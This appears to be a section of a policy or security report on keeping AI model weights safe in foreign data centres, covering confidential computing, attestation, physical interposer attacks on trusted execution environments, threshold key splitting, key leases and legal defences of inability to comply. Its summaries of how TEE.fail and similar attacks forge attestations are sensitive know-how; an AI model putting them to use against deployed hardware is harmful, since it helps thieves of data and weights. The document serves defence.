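Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describe the parts of this process that happen on the chips.

In the hypothetical seizure described earlier, the local engineers copied the weights in only two hours. On a machine with confidential computing, an engineer with full administrator rights would see only encrypted memory. Installing software that copies the weights would change the hash, so the machine would not get the key the next time it started.

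The check normally happens only once, when the machine starts. A government that kept the power on could therefore go on using the model through its ordinary interface without seeing the weights. To prevent this, the developer could require a check every hour and program the approved software to erase the weights if it gets no answer. But any internet fault lasting more than an hour would then take down the service, and hosts already worry about losing it.

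Attestation also shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. In the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual complains that Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines but not the firmware's source code. Microsoft has published the source code of its equivalent layer, but customers can't confirm that the running copy came from that code. A developer that rents such machines still has to trust the cloud company's software, which is a problem if a government can order the company to change it.

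### Which chips and links are covered

A large model runs on many GPUs, which constantly exchange data over fast links that Nvidia calls NVLink. Each generation of Nvidia's hardware has protected more of this traffic.

| Nvidia generation | Largest protected group | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Up to 8 GPUs in one server | Not encrypted when several GPUs work together |
| Blackwell | Up to 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
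| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one rack | Encrypted |

On Hopper, Nvidia left the links unencrypted to improve performance. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attack could expose the data on them. It added that an attacker might struggle to find equipment that can read the links, because their design is proprietary. A government would have less trouble with this than a criminal would.

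The largest models may not fit within one protected group of GPUs. A Blackwell B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight of them holds about 1.46 terabytes. A model with two trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes and would have to run across at least two servers. Nvidia's protection doesn't extend to the ordinary network between servers (Jain, Go and Mahajan, *CloakLM*, 2026), so the developer would have to encrypt that traffic in software. A Vera Rubin rack has enough memory to hold such a model several times over, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single security domain.

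The main processor encrypts its memory, but the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, which is protected only by access controls. Jain and colleagues say this is because the GPU reads the weights for every token, and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Anyone who got past the access controls, for example by probing the hardware, could read the weights.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing used to have a reputation for being slow, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier estimates of slowdowns of 10–20%. The most detailed recent measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off.

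With well-configured software, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With unadjusted standard software, a smaller model on a single GPU lost 34–39%. Training speed on eight GPUs fell by 10–13%.

Most of the large slowdowns came from the way the main processor gives the GPU its instructions. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In a test program that sent 181 instructions for every token, this made the protected version 2.4 times slower. When the researchers bundled the instructions so that the processor could send them all at once, the protected version was only 4% slower. The remaining slowdown comes mainly from encrypting the links between GPUs, so it grows when a developer spreads a model over more GPUs.

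Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its own tests of a model with 397 billion parameters on newer B300 GPUs found losses of between 1% and 7.5%. Only two of the 14 settings reached 98%, and the average was about 96%. Nvidia sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both have an interest in good results. But their results are similar, and Asad and Grunseid also published their unfavorable results.

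Losing a few percent of speed is not a good reason to leave a foreign site unprotected. The inconvenience to engineers may matter more, because the protection deliberately disables some tools they use to find out why a model is running slowly. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

### What happens when the attacker owns the building

Unlike an ordinary hacker, a host government can enter the building, keep the machines for months and bring in laboratory equipment. The makers of hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model runs do not claim to stop such an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues note in their draft standard for the highest security level that commercial threat models (the lists of attacks a product is meant to resist) exclude physical attacks.

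Three university projects in 2025 showed how much that exclusion matters. In each, researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's main processor and its memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Protection broken | Cost of equipment | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel SGX, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key for signing false attestations |
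| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Signing keys, including one for false attestations |

Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV are protected areas that engineers call trusted execution environments, or TEEs. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that previous work had put the cost of this kind of attack on a TEE at about $170,000. They built their equipment from second-hand parts using tweezers and a soldering iron.

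TEE.fail is the most relevant of the three to AI, because Nvidia's current servers rely on Intel TDX or AMD SEV. It exploits the predictable way these processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeats and gradually infer what they mean. Intel and AMD accepted this weakness to encrypt much more memory.

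An attacker with a stolen signing key can make an unprotected machine look protected. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI software without protection, partly by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. If an attacker did this to a developer, the developer's server in its home country would accept the reports and send the key for the weights to a machine that the host could read.

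However, Chuang and colleagues did not extract the GPU's own key or read a large model's weights from the GPU's memory, and no one seems to have published such an attack on a Blackwell GPU. A Blackwell GPU's memory is in the same package as its processor, which makes it harder to tap than memory modules that plug into a circuit board. A national laboratory might be able to carry out such an attack, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

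### The makers' responses

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said it could not change the memory encryption with an update. The affected Intel processors will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

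The makers expect the data centre's owner to keep intruders out, which is reasonable for an ordinary customer. Large cloud companies secure their sites well, with guards, cameras and fingerprint or iris checks, and an outsider would struggle to fit an interposer there unnoticed. The *Permissionless TEEs* post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying the technology's purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Glaze rejected the stronger aim of not having to trust the host at all.

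For a model abroad, however, the people who control physical access to the hardware may answer to the government that wants the weights. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as two ways an attacker could get the necessary access, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. Officials might only need to schedule maintenance at a site owned by a state-linked firm, whereas at an American company's own site they would need to get past its guards or recruit one of its technicians.

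Since the attacks became public, some users of this hardware have begun to check where a machine is, or to accept only processors on an approved list. Without a list, someone could use a signing key stolen from any genuine processor to certify a machine anywhere. Intel has also proposed a way for the company that holds a processor to sign a statement confirming that it does. But in a foreign data centre, the host can reach the approved processors, and the company signing the statement may be under the host's orders.

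A developer can make better use of the list by treating interruptions as suspicious, because fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off. If a server went offline without explanation, the developer could set its key server to withhold the weights until someone the developer trusted had inspected the machine. These inspections would be expensive at a site with thousands of servers, where some fail every day. They would also work only if the inspector were free to report what they found.

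### What newer hardware changes

Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack removes one weakness, the dependence on Intel's or AMD's memory encryption, because Nvidia makes the rack's main processors as well as its GPUs. According to VentureBeat's coverage of the product's announcement in January 2026, Vera Rubin encrypts every connection across the rack.

Encryption alone would not stop an attack like TEE.fail, which read memory that was already encrypted. Protection also depends on whether the same data always produces the same ciphertext, and whether the chip detects someone replacing new data with old. Independent researchers do not seem to have published a physical test of Vera Rubin yet, so a developer that expects a hostile host shouldn't assume it is safe.

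Thiergart and colleagues want the GPU's security not to depend on the main processor. On Blackwell, the isolation of the GPU's memory and the checks on the code it runs both rely on the main processor's protected area. They mention Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the main processor out of the trusted part of the system. They also worry that someone controlling the server could combine permitted operations in an order that leaks the weights, even if each operation is harmless on its own. They warn that such features take years to develop, so AI companies need to ask chip makers for them early.

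### Enclosures that erase their contents

Banks already protect their most important cryptographic keys with small sealed devices called hardware security modules. If sensors in the more secure versions detect drilling, unusual temperatures or an opened case, the device erases the keys before an intruder can read them.

An AI server could do the same, erasing the weights and keys as soon as someone opened the case, without a connection to head office or a decision by anyone. This would make it much harder to fit an interposer or probe a running GPU. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this sort of protection everywhere that readable data exists, including the parts of the GPU that do the calculations.

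An enclosure that erases its contents when someone tampers with it is much harder to build for a GPU than for a bank's keys. The security module that holds a bank's keys contains a fairly simple, low-power chip, while a B300 GPU can draw 1,100 watts, and the heat has to get out through the enclosure. AI servers also break down often, and technicians couldn't repair one without erasing its contents. A false alarm would erase them too, but the developer could send the weights again.

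*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would hold the weights and do all the calculations. It would accept requests and return answers but have no function for copying the weights. The researchers think that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. The experts they consulted still ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among security priorities and the module eighth, which makes sense because companies can already buy confidential computing.

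The full module is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance good enough to stop a state will alone take between 18 months and four years. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could benefit from some of their recommendations. Even a perfect module would not stop a host from imitating the model through distillation.

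### Scrambling the layout of the weights

CloakLM provides some protection using software alone, by making a stolen copy of a GPU's memory hard to interpret. AI software normally stores weights in long, orderly stretches, so someone with a copy of the memory can work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters their contents around the memory, while the software running the model keeps a map of where they are. It also sends meaningless traffic over the link to the GPU, which slows down anyone copying the memory over that link.

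Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters. Without CloakLM, they could copy a GPU's memory and reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours, but with it they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The models took longer to load but answered no more slowly.

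These are good results for a tool of about 300 lines of code, but they don't apply to most host governments. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker has not compromised the server's operating system, which can read the map. They also tested an attacker with eight hours, whereas a government that copied the memory could work on it for months. They aim only to make theft harder, and accept that someone with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover data from it.

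CloakLM is most useful against someone with partial access, such as another customer in the same data centre or an agent who can attach a device to one cable. It also complements Nvidia's confidential computing by scrambling the weights in the one place where Nvidia's system leaves them readable.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A limit on outgoing bandwidth can slow the theft of a model's weights while still letting its answers through, because the answers are much smaller. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could send that over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 27 minutes, but would need about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. By then a newer model might have replaced the stolen one, and the developer would have had half a year to notice the theft.

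Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit so that an intruder who takes over the software can't raise it. They suggest saving capacity by removing the model's hidden reasoning before its answers leave the protected area. They have not yet decided how high the limit should be, and they acknowledge the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

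That condition is easier to meet for a company using a model internally than for one with many customers. A token of text takes up about four bytes, and a fast service sends each user around 50 tokens a second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would serve only about 600 people at a time. Serving 100,000 people at a time would require a limit of at least 160 megabits per second, and at that speed someone could copy out the weights in 28 hours.

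A thief who used all of that capacity would block the customers' answers, and someone would notice. Copying the weights with a tenth of it would take about 12 days and attract less attention. Rounding each weight to half a byte would halve the time but make the copy somewhat worse. At a busy commercial site, the limit gives the developer days to detect a theft, and the developer has to combine it with monitoring by people outside the host country.

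Bandwidth limits work against hackers and against a single compelled engineer who has to send the file out through the network. They do nothing if officials remove the disks, because the data then bypass the network. A government that controls the building could also connect its own cable between the servers and the device that limits bandwidth. In either case, it can read the data only if they are unencrypted or someone within its reach can supply the key.

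## Keys held outside the host country and the defence of being unable to comply

If nobody in the host country can supply the key, local staff cannot obey an order to decrypt the weights. RIM likewise could not decrypt corporate BlackBerry email in India, because its customers held the keys.

A company that refuses to comply may change its mind when the fines grow or the police detain someone. Being unable to comply removes that possibility because there is nothing to hand over, but it protects the company only if the inability is real and the government believes it.

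### Keys in another country

Under external key custody, the operator encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves a hardware security module abroad. Each time a server in the host country starts, it sends the encrypted key to the module, which decrypts and returns it only if the server passes the attestation check. Google and AWS sell simpler versions of this to customers who don't want a cloud company to hold their master keys.

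A server that loses power then can't reload the model without permission from abroad, but one that is still running already has the key.

Short-lived keys reduce this risk. The module gives the server a lease of, say, four hours, and the approved software erases the key and the weights if nobody renews the lease. In the hypothetical seizure, soldiers cut the cables at 05:00 and engineers reached the decrypted weights at 10:00. A four-hour lease would have run out by 09:00, even if head office had not responded to the alarm.

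A longer lease keeps the service running through longer internet faults but gives a government more time to get at the weights. The lease works only while the approved software is running, so someone who controls the machine could pause it before the erasure and study the chips in a laboratory. Hardware that resists physical attack is therefore still needed.

### A key in five parts

If there is a single master key, anyone seeking access needs to obtain only that key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. Engineers call a key divided this way a threshold key.

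Suppose the developer wants to split the key 7 into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. The developer picks two random numbers, 4 and 2, and calculates 7 + 4x + 2x² for each x from 1 to 5. Each share is the remainder after dividing the result by 17.

| Share | Calculation | Remainder | Where the holder is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 4 + 2 = 13 | 13 | United States (home) |
| 2 | 7 + 8 + 8 = 23 | 6 | United States (home) |
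| 3 | 7 + 12 + 18 = 37 | 3 | Norway |
| 4 | 7 + 16 + 32 = 55 | 4 | Norway |
| 5 | 7 + 20 + 50 = 77 | 9 | Japan |

The key can be rebuilt from shares 1, 2 and 3 by subtracting three times share 2 from three times share 1 and adding share 3. That gives 39 − 18 + 3 = 24, and the key is 7, the remainder when 24 is divided by 17.

If the US government seized shares 1 and 2, it could work out only that the key is the remainder when 21 plus share 3 is divided by 17. Share 3 could be any number from 0 to 16, so the key could also be any of those numbers. More computing power would not help. Real keys can be split the same way, using numbers of up to 78 digits.

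No country has more than two shares, so at least three remain elsewhere. A single government therefore can't rebuild the key, and locking up the shares on its territory won't stop others from rebuilding it.

| Government | Shares it can seize | What it can force alone | What it would need to rebuild the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | None | Local staff can switch off servers or cut cables | At least two other governments |
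| United States | 2 | Release of shares 1 and 2 | Norway or Japan |
| Norway | 2 | Release of shares 3 and 4 | The United States or Japan |
| Japan | 1 | Release of share 5 | The United States or Norway |

This table is based on the assumption that each government can reach only the holders on its own territory. If the Norwegian and Japanese holders were subsidiaries of the American developer, a US court could order the parent to collect their shares, since the test is whether the parent has possession, custody or control of the shares, wherever they are held. The holders should therefore be independent, and their contracts should let them release a share only to an approved machine and never to the developer, because a contractual right to demand the shares might count as control.

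The shares also have to be combined somewhere. If they were combined on an ordinary server in Oslo, that server would hold the whole key and Norway could seize it. Each holder should therefore check the attestation separately and send its share, encrypted, directly into the protected memory of the machine that will run the model.

### Does the law accept inability?

American telephone law explicitly protects carriers that can't decrypt their customers' communications. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* (1994), part of CALEA, a carrier has to decrypt a customer's communication only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The law also gives police no power to require or forbid a particular design, so a carrier may choose a system it can't decrypt. Chatbots probably fall outside CALEA, in which case their developers have neither the duty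 to prepare for wiretaps nor this protection.

Lavabit, a small American email company, could have complied but refused. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for data about the emails of one user, reportedly Edward Snowden. The order covered details such as the sender, recipient and time, but not the contents. The appeal judgment, *In Re* (Agee, 2014), describes how Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, led agents to believe that he could decrypt the user's information but did not want to "defeat [its] own system". He later offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days. The government wanted the data immediately and had no way to check his work, so it demanded the company's encryption keys.

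Lavabit had only five pairs of keys for about 400,000 users, so handing them over would expose them all. Levison first supplied the keys as an 11-page printout in tiny, mostly illegible type. The court imposed a $5,000 daily penalty, and two days later he delivered usable keys and closed the company. The appeals court upheld the penalty because Lavabit had not raised its main legal arguments in time. As *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* points out, the appeals court did not decide whether the law on collecting this kind of data requires a company to disclose its keys.

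Because Lavabit used the same keys for all its customers, it also struggled to offer the government narrower access. An AI company could encrypt each customer's inference logs with a separate key, so that an order about one customer would not put the others' logs at risk.

Apple had a better claim to be unable to comply. After a terrorist attack killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI could not open an iPhone used by one of the attackers. Apple didn't have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. But Apple could write new software for the phone, and iPhones accept only software that Apple has signed.

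On 16 February 2016 the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California issued its *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016). The court required Apple to provide help that would disable a phone's automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically and remove the delays between guesses. It suggested a signed file that would run only on that phone, and gave Apple five business days to object that the work was unreasonably burdensome.

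Apple refused to comply. In its *Apple iPhone Access Motion to Compel* (2016), the U.S. Department of Justice complained that the company wanted "technology, rather than the law, to control access to data", and argued that Apple still had the technical ability to obey. Apple replied that the software would create a back door that others could exploit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, the government found another way into the phone and withdrew on 28 March, and the judge cancelled the order the next day.

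In a separate New York case, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* (Orenstein, 2016), the judge refused to make Apple bypass a phone's passcode, holding that the All Writs Act, the 1789 law behind both requests, did not allow it in those circumstances. No appeals court ruled on either dispute, so it remains unclear whether an American court can make a company write software that defeats its own security. An AI developer that can't see inside its protected servers but can sign new software for them would be in Apple's position.

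British law is stricter. A company that receives an interception warrant need only take steps that are reasonably practicable. But under *Duty of operators to assist with implementation* (2020), a company that has also received a technical capability notice must do whatever would have been practicable if it had obeyed the notice, so it can't ignore the notice and then plead inability. Knowingly failing to assist carries up to two years in prison. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* applies the same practicability test to hacking warrants, the kind that could reach model weights.

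A company that makes itself unable to comply before it launches a service may still have acted too late. According to *Technical capability notices*, the Home Secretary can serve a notice on a company that only plans to start a service. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* also allows notices requiring companies that have helped with warrants to tell the government about specified changes before making them. The Home Office, as quoted in techUK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing*, said this would not let it block a change. But a developer that reported a plan to move its keys abroad would give the government time to serve a capability notice before the move.

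A provider that is unable to comply across a whole service is probably safer in Australia than in Britain, because Australia's *Telecommunications Act 1997* bars authorities from requiring systemic weaknesses.

| Law | Is inability an excuse? | Can the government require the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| CALEA (US) | Yes, for encryption the carrier can't undo | No, it can't dictate designs |
| All Writs Act (US) | Unsettled if the company could write new software | Unsettled |
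| Investigatory Powers Act (Britain) | Yes, unless a notice required the ability | Yes |
| Telecommunications Act (Australia) | Probably, if complying would need a systemic weakness | Yes, short of a systemic weakness |

### Inability before and after an order

Courts are much less tolerant of a company that makes itself unable to comply after an order arrives. In a 1983 tax case, the US Supreme Court accepted present inability as a defence to civil contempt, but required anyone claiming it to produce evidence of it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun, is a separate crime under US law, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

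In Britain, once officials show that someone had a key, the courts presume that the person still has it unless there is evidence to the contrary. A developer with short-lived keys should therefore keep records of when each key expired.

Letting a key's lease expire falls between designing a limit before an order and destroying the key after one. The developer chose the four-hour limit long before the order, but somebody still decides whether to renew the lease. A court could order head office to keep renewing it, much as the New York judge made OpenAI suspend its routine deletion, and could treat a failure to renew as disobedience. The developer's position is better if it told customers and the host about the limit from the start, and if nobody subject to the court can extend the lease.

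### Testing the design

If the police threatened an engineer with prison, the engineer could truthfully say that three people in other countries would have to act to release the key. The police might not believe this, or might detain the engineer to put pressure on head office. Binding the holders to release their shares of the key only to approved machines makes such a detention much less useful, though it protects the weights more than the engineer. Developers can reduce the danger by showing officials in advance how the system works and by giving local staff no special access. A state-appointed manager who followed the usual procedure for requesting a key would then get only another sealed server.

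The software is a more promising target for a government. If the government can get an altered version signed and approved, the holders of the key shares will release the key to a program that copies the weights. The developer can divide the signing key in the same way as the master key, and publish a hash of every approved version so that a version made for a single site would be easy to notice. But outside holders are unlikely to read every line of a large update, and a government could hide a copying function in a routine fix. The home government is better placed than the host government to order such a change.

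The US government doesn't need the master key to get an American developer's weights, because the developer has its own copy in the United States. The threshold arrangement is more useful for protecting a foreign ministry's logs from the US government, or for keeping a model running when the US government wants it shut down. The three holders outside the United States could in theory keep renewing the lease, but the US government could threaten them with export-control penalties, and a Norwegian bank with American business might well obey.

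If the host blocks the renewal signal, its hospitals and ministries lose the model within four hours, and it still doesn't get the weights. That is a strong deterrent in peacetime, but a government at war may accept the loss. A more careful government could quietly replace the local managers, let the leases renew as usual and give its laboratories months to attack the hardware. The holders therefore need independent evidence that the site hasn't been taken over, such as regular visits by inspectors whom the host doesn't employ.

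### Why remote cut-off alarms the host

A lease protects the developer because it works without anyone's help inside the host country. But it also lets people abroad end a public service there by doing nothing. The host has reason to worry about this even if it trusts the developer, because a developer can be forced to withdraw a model, as Anthropic was with two models under the order of June 2026.

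A host could ask to hold share 5 in Japan's place. It and Norway could then rebuild the key without American consent, which would protect the host from a cut-off but would also let the two governments take the weights. Making the shares usable only inside approved machines would let Norway and the host keep the service running without being able to read the weights, provided that the hardware resists tampering and neither government can change the list of approved software.

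The length of a lease can also differ by model. A hospital might run an older model on a 30-day lease, long enough to arrange a replacement, while the developer's strongest model has a four-hour lease. The developer would accept a much greater risk of losing the older weights to give the hospital a reliable service.

### Keeping the strongest models at home

A host country can't seize weights that never enter it. The developer can run its strongest model at home and answer foreign users over the internet. A user in Abu Dhabi waits for a 110-millisecond round trip only once per answer. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds to produce, so the distance adds about 1%. An AI agent that makes 300 requests one after another would wait an extra 33 seconds in total.

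The larger drawbacks are scarce electricity at home and data residency rules, which sent developers abroad in the first place. The developer's home government would also have easier access to users' conversations.

A compromise is to place a weaker model abroad and send only the hardest requests home. In the earlier example with invented figures, the host would issue an order if the chance of exposure was below 15%. If the copy were worth $500 million to the host instead of $3 billion, that threshold would fall to 2.5%.

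The developer could instead split one model so that no site holds all of it. Suppose most layers run abroad and the last few at home. Each token then needs a round trip between the sites, which for a large model might mean sending home 16,384 two-byte numbers, or about 33 kilobytes. The table assumes 20 milliseconds of calculation per token and leaves out the user's prompt.

| Placement | Time for a 500-token answer | Data between sites per answer | What the host could seize |
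|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the host country | 10 seconds | None | Everything |
| Whole model at home | 10.1 seconds | About 2 kilobytes | No weights |
| Split between host and home, 110 ms apart | 65 seconds | About 16 megabytes | Part of the model |
| Split between two countries 500 km apart | 12.5 seconds | About 16 megabytes | Part of the model, in each country |

Splitting a model between host and home is slower than running it all at home and exposes more of the model. The main advantage is that most of the calculation uses foreign electricity. A small model abroad could speed up the split by predicting several tokens ahead, so that one round trip is enough to check them all, but this would probably still be slower than running everything at home. Splitting the model between neighbouring countries is more practical, and either government would need the other's cooperation to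 obtain the whole model.

Splitting a model between the host and home countries also conflicts with the limits on outgoing data. Serving 100,000 simultaneous users would require a connection of about 200 gigabits per second between the two sites, fast enough to carry away a two-terabyte model in 80 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each group of machines with direct access to the weights inside a single facility, which rules out splitting a model across two sites.

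A partial copy can't produce answers by itself, but it may still be valuable. RAND notes that someone might infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights, so the holder could work out roughly what is missing. In experiments published in 2024, researchers removed up to about half the layers of some open models and, after a little retraining, found only a small drop on multiple-choice tests. They removed mostly later layers, and reasoning suffered sooner than factual recall.

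A host that controlled the foreign site could also record what the site sent home and what came back, and use these pairs to train replacements for the missing layers. If the developer kept only a tenth of the model at home, the host could probably build a usable but weaker version for far less than it would cost to train one from scratch. Keeping more layers at home would make that harder but also use more electricity there.
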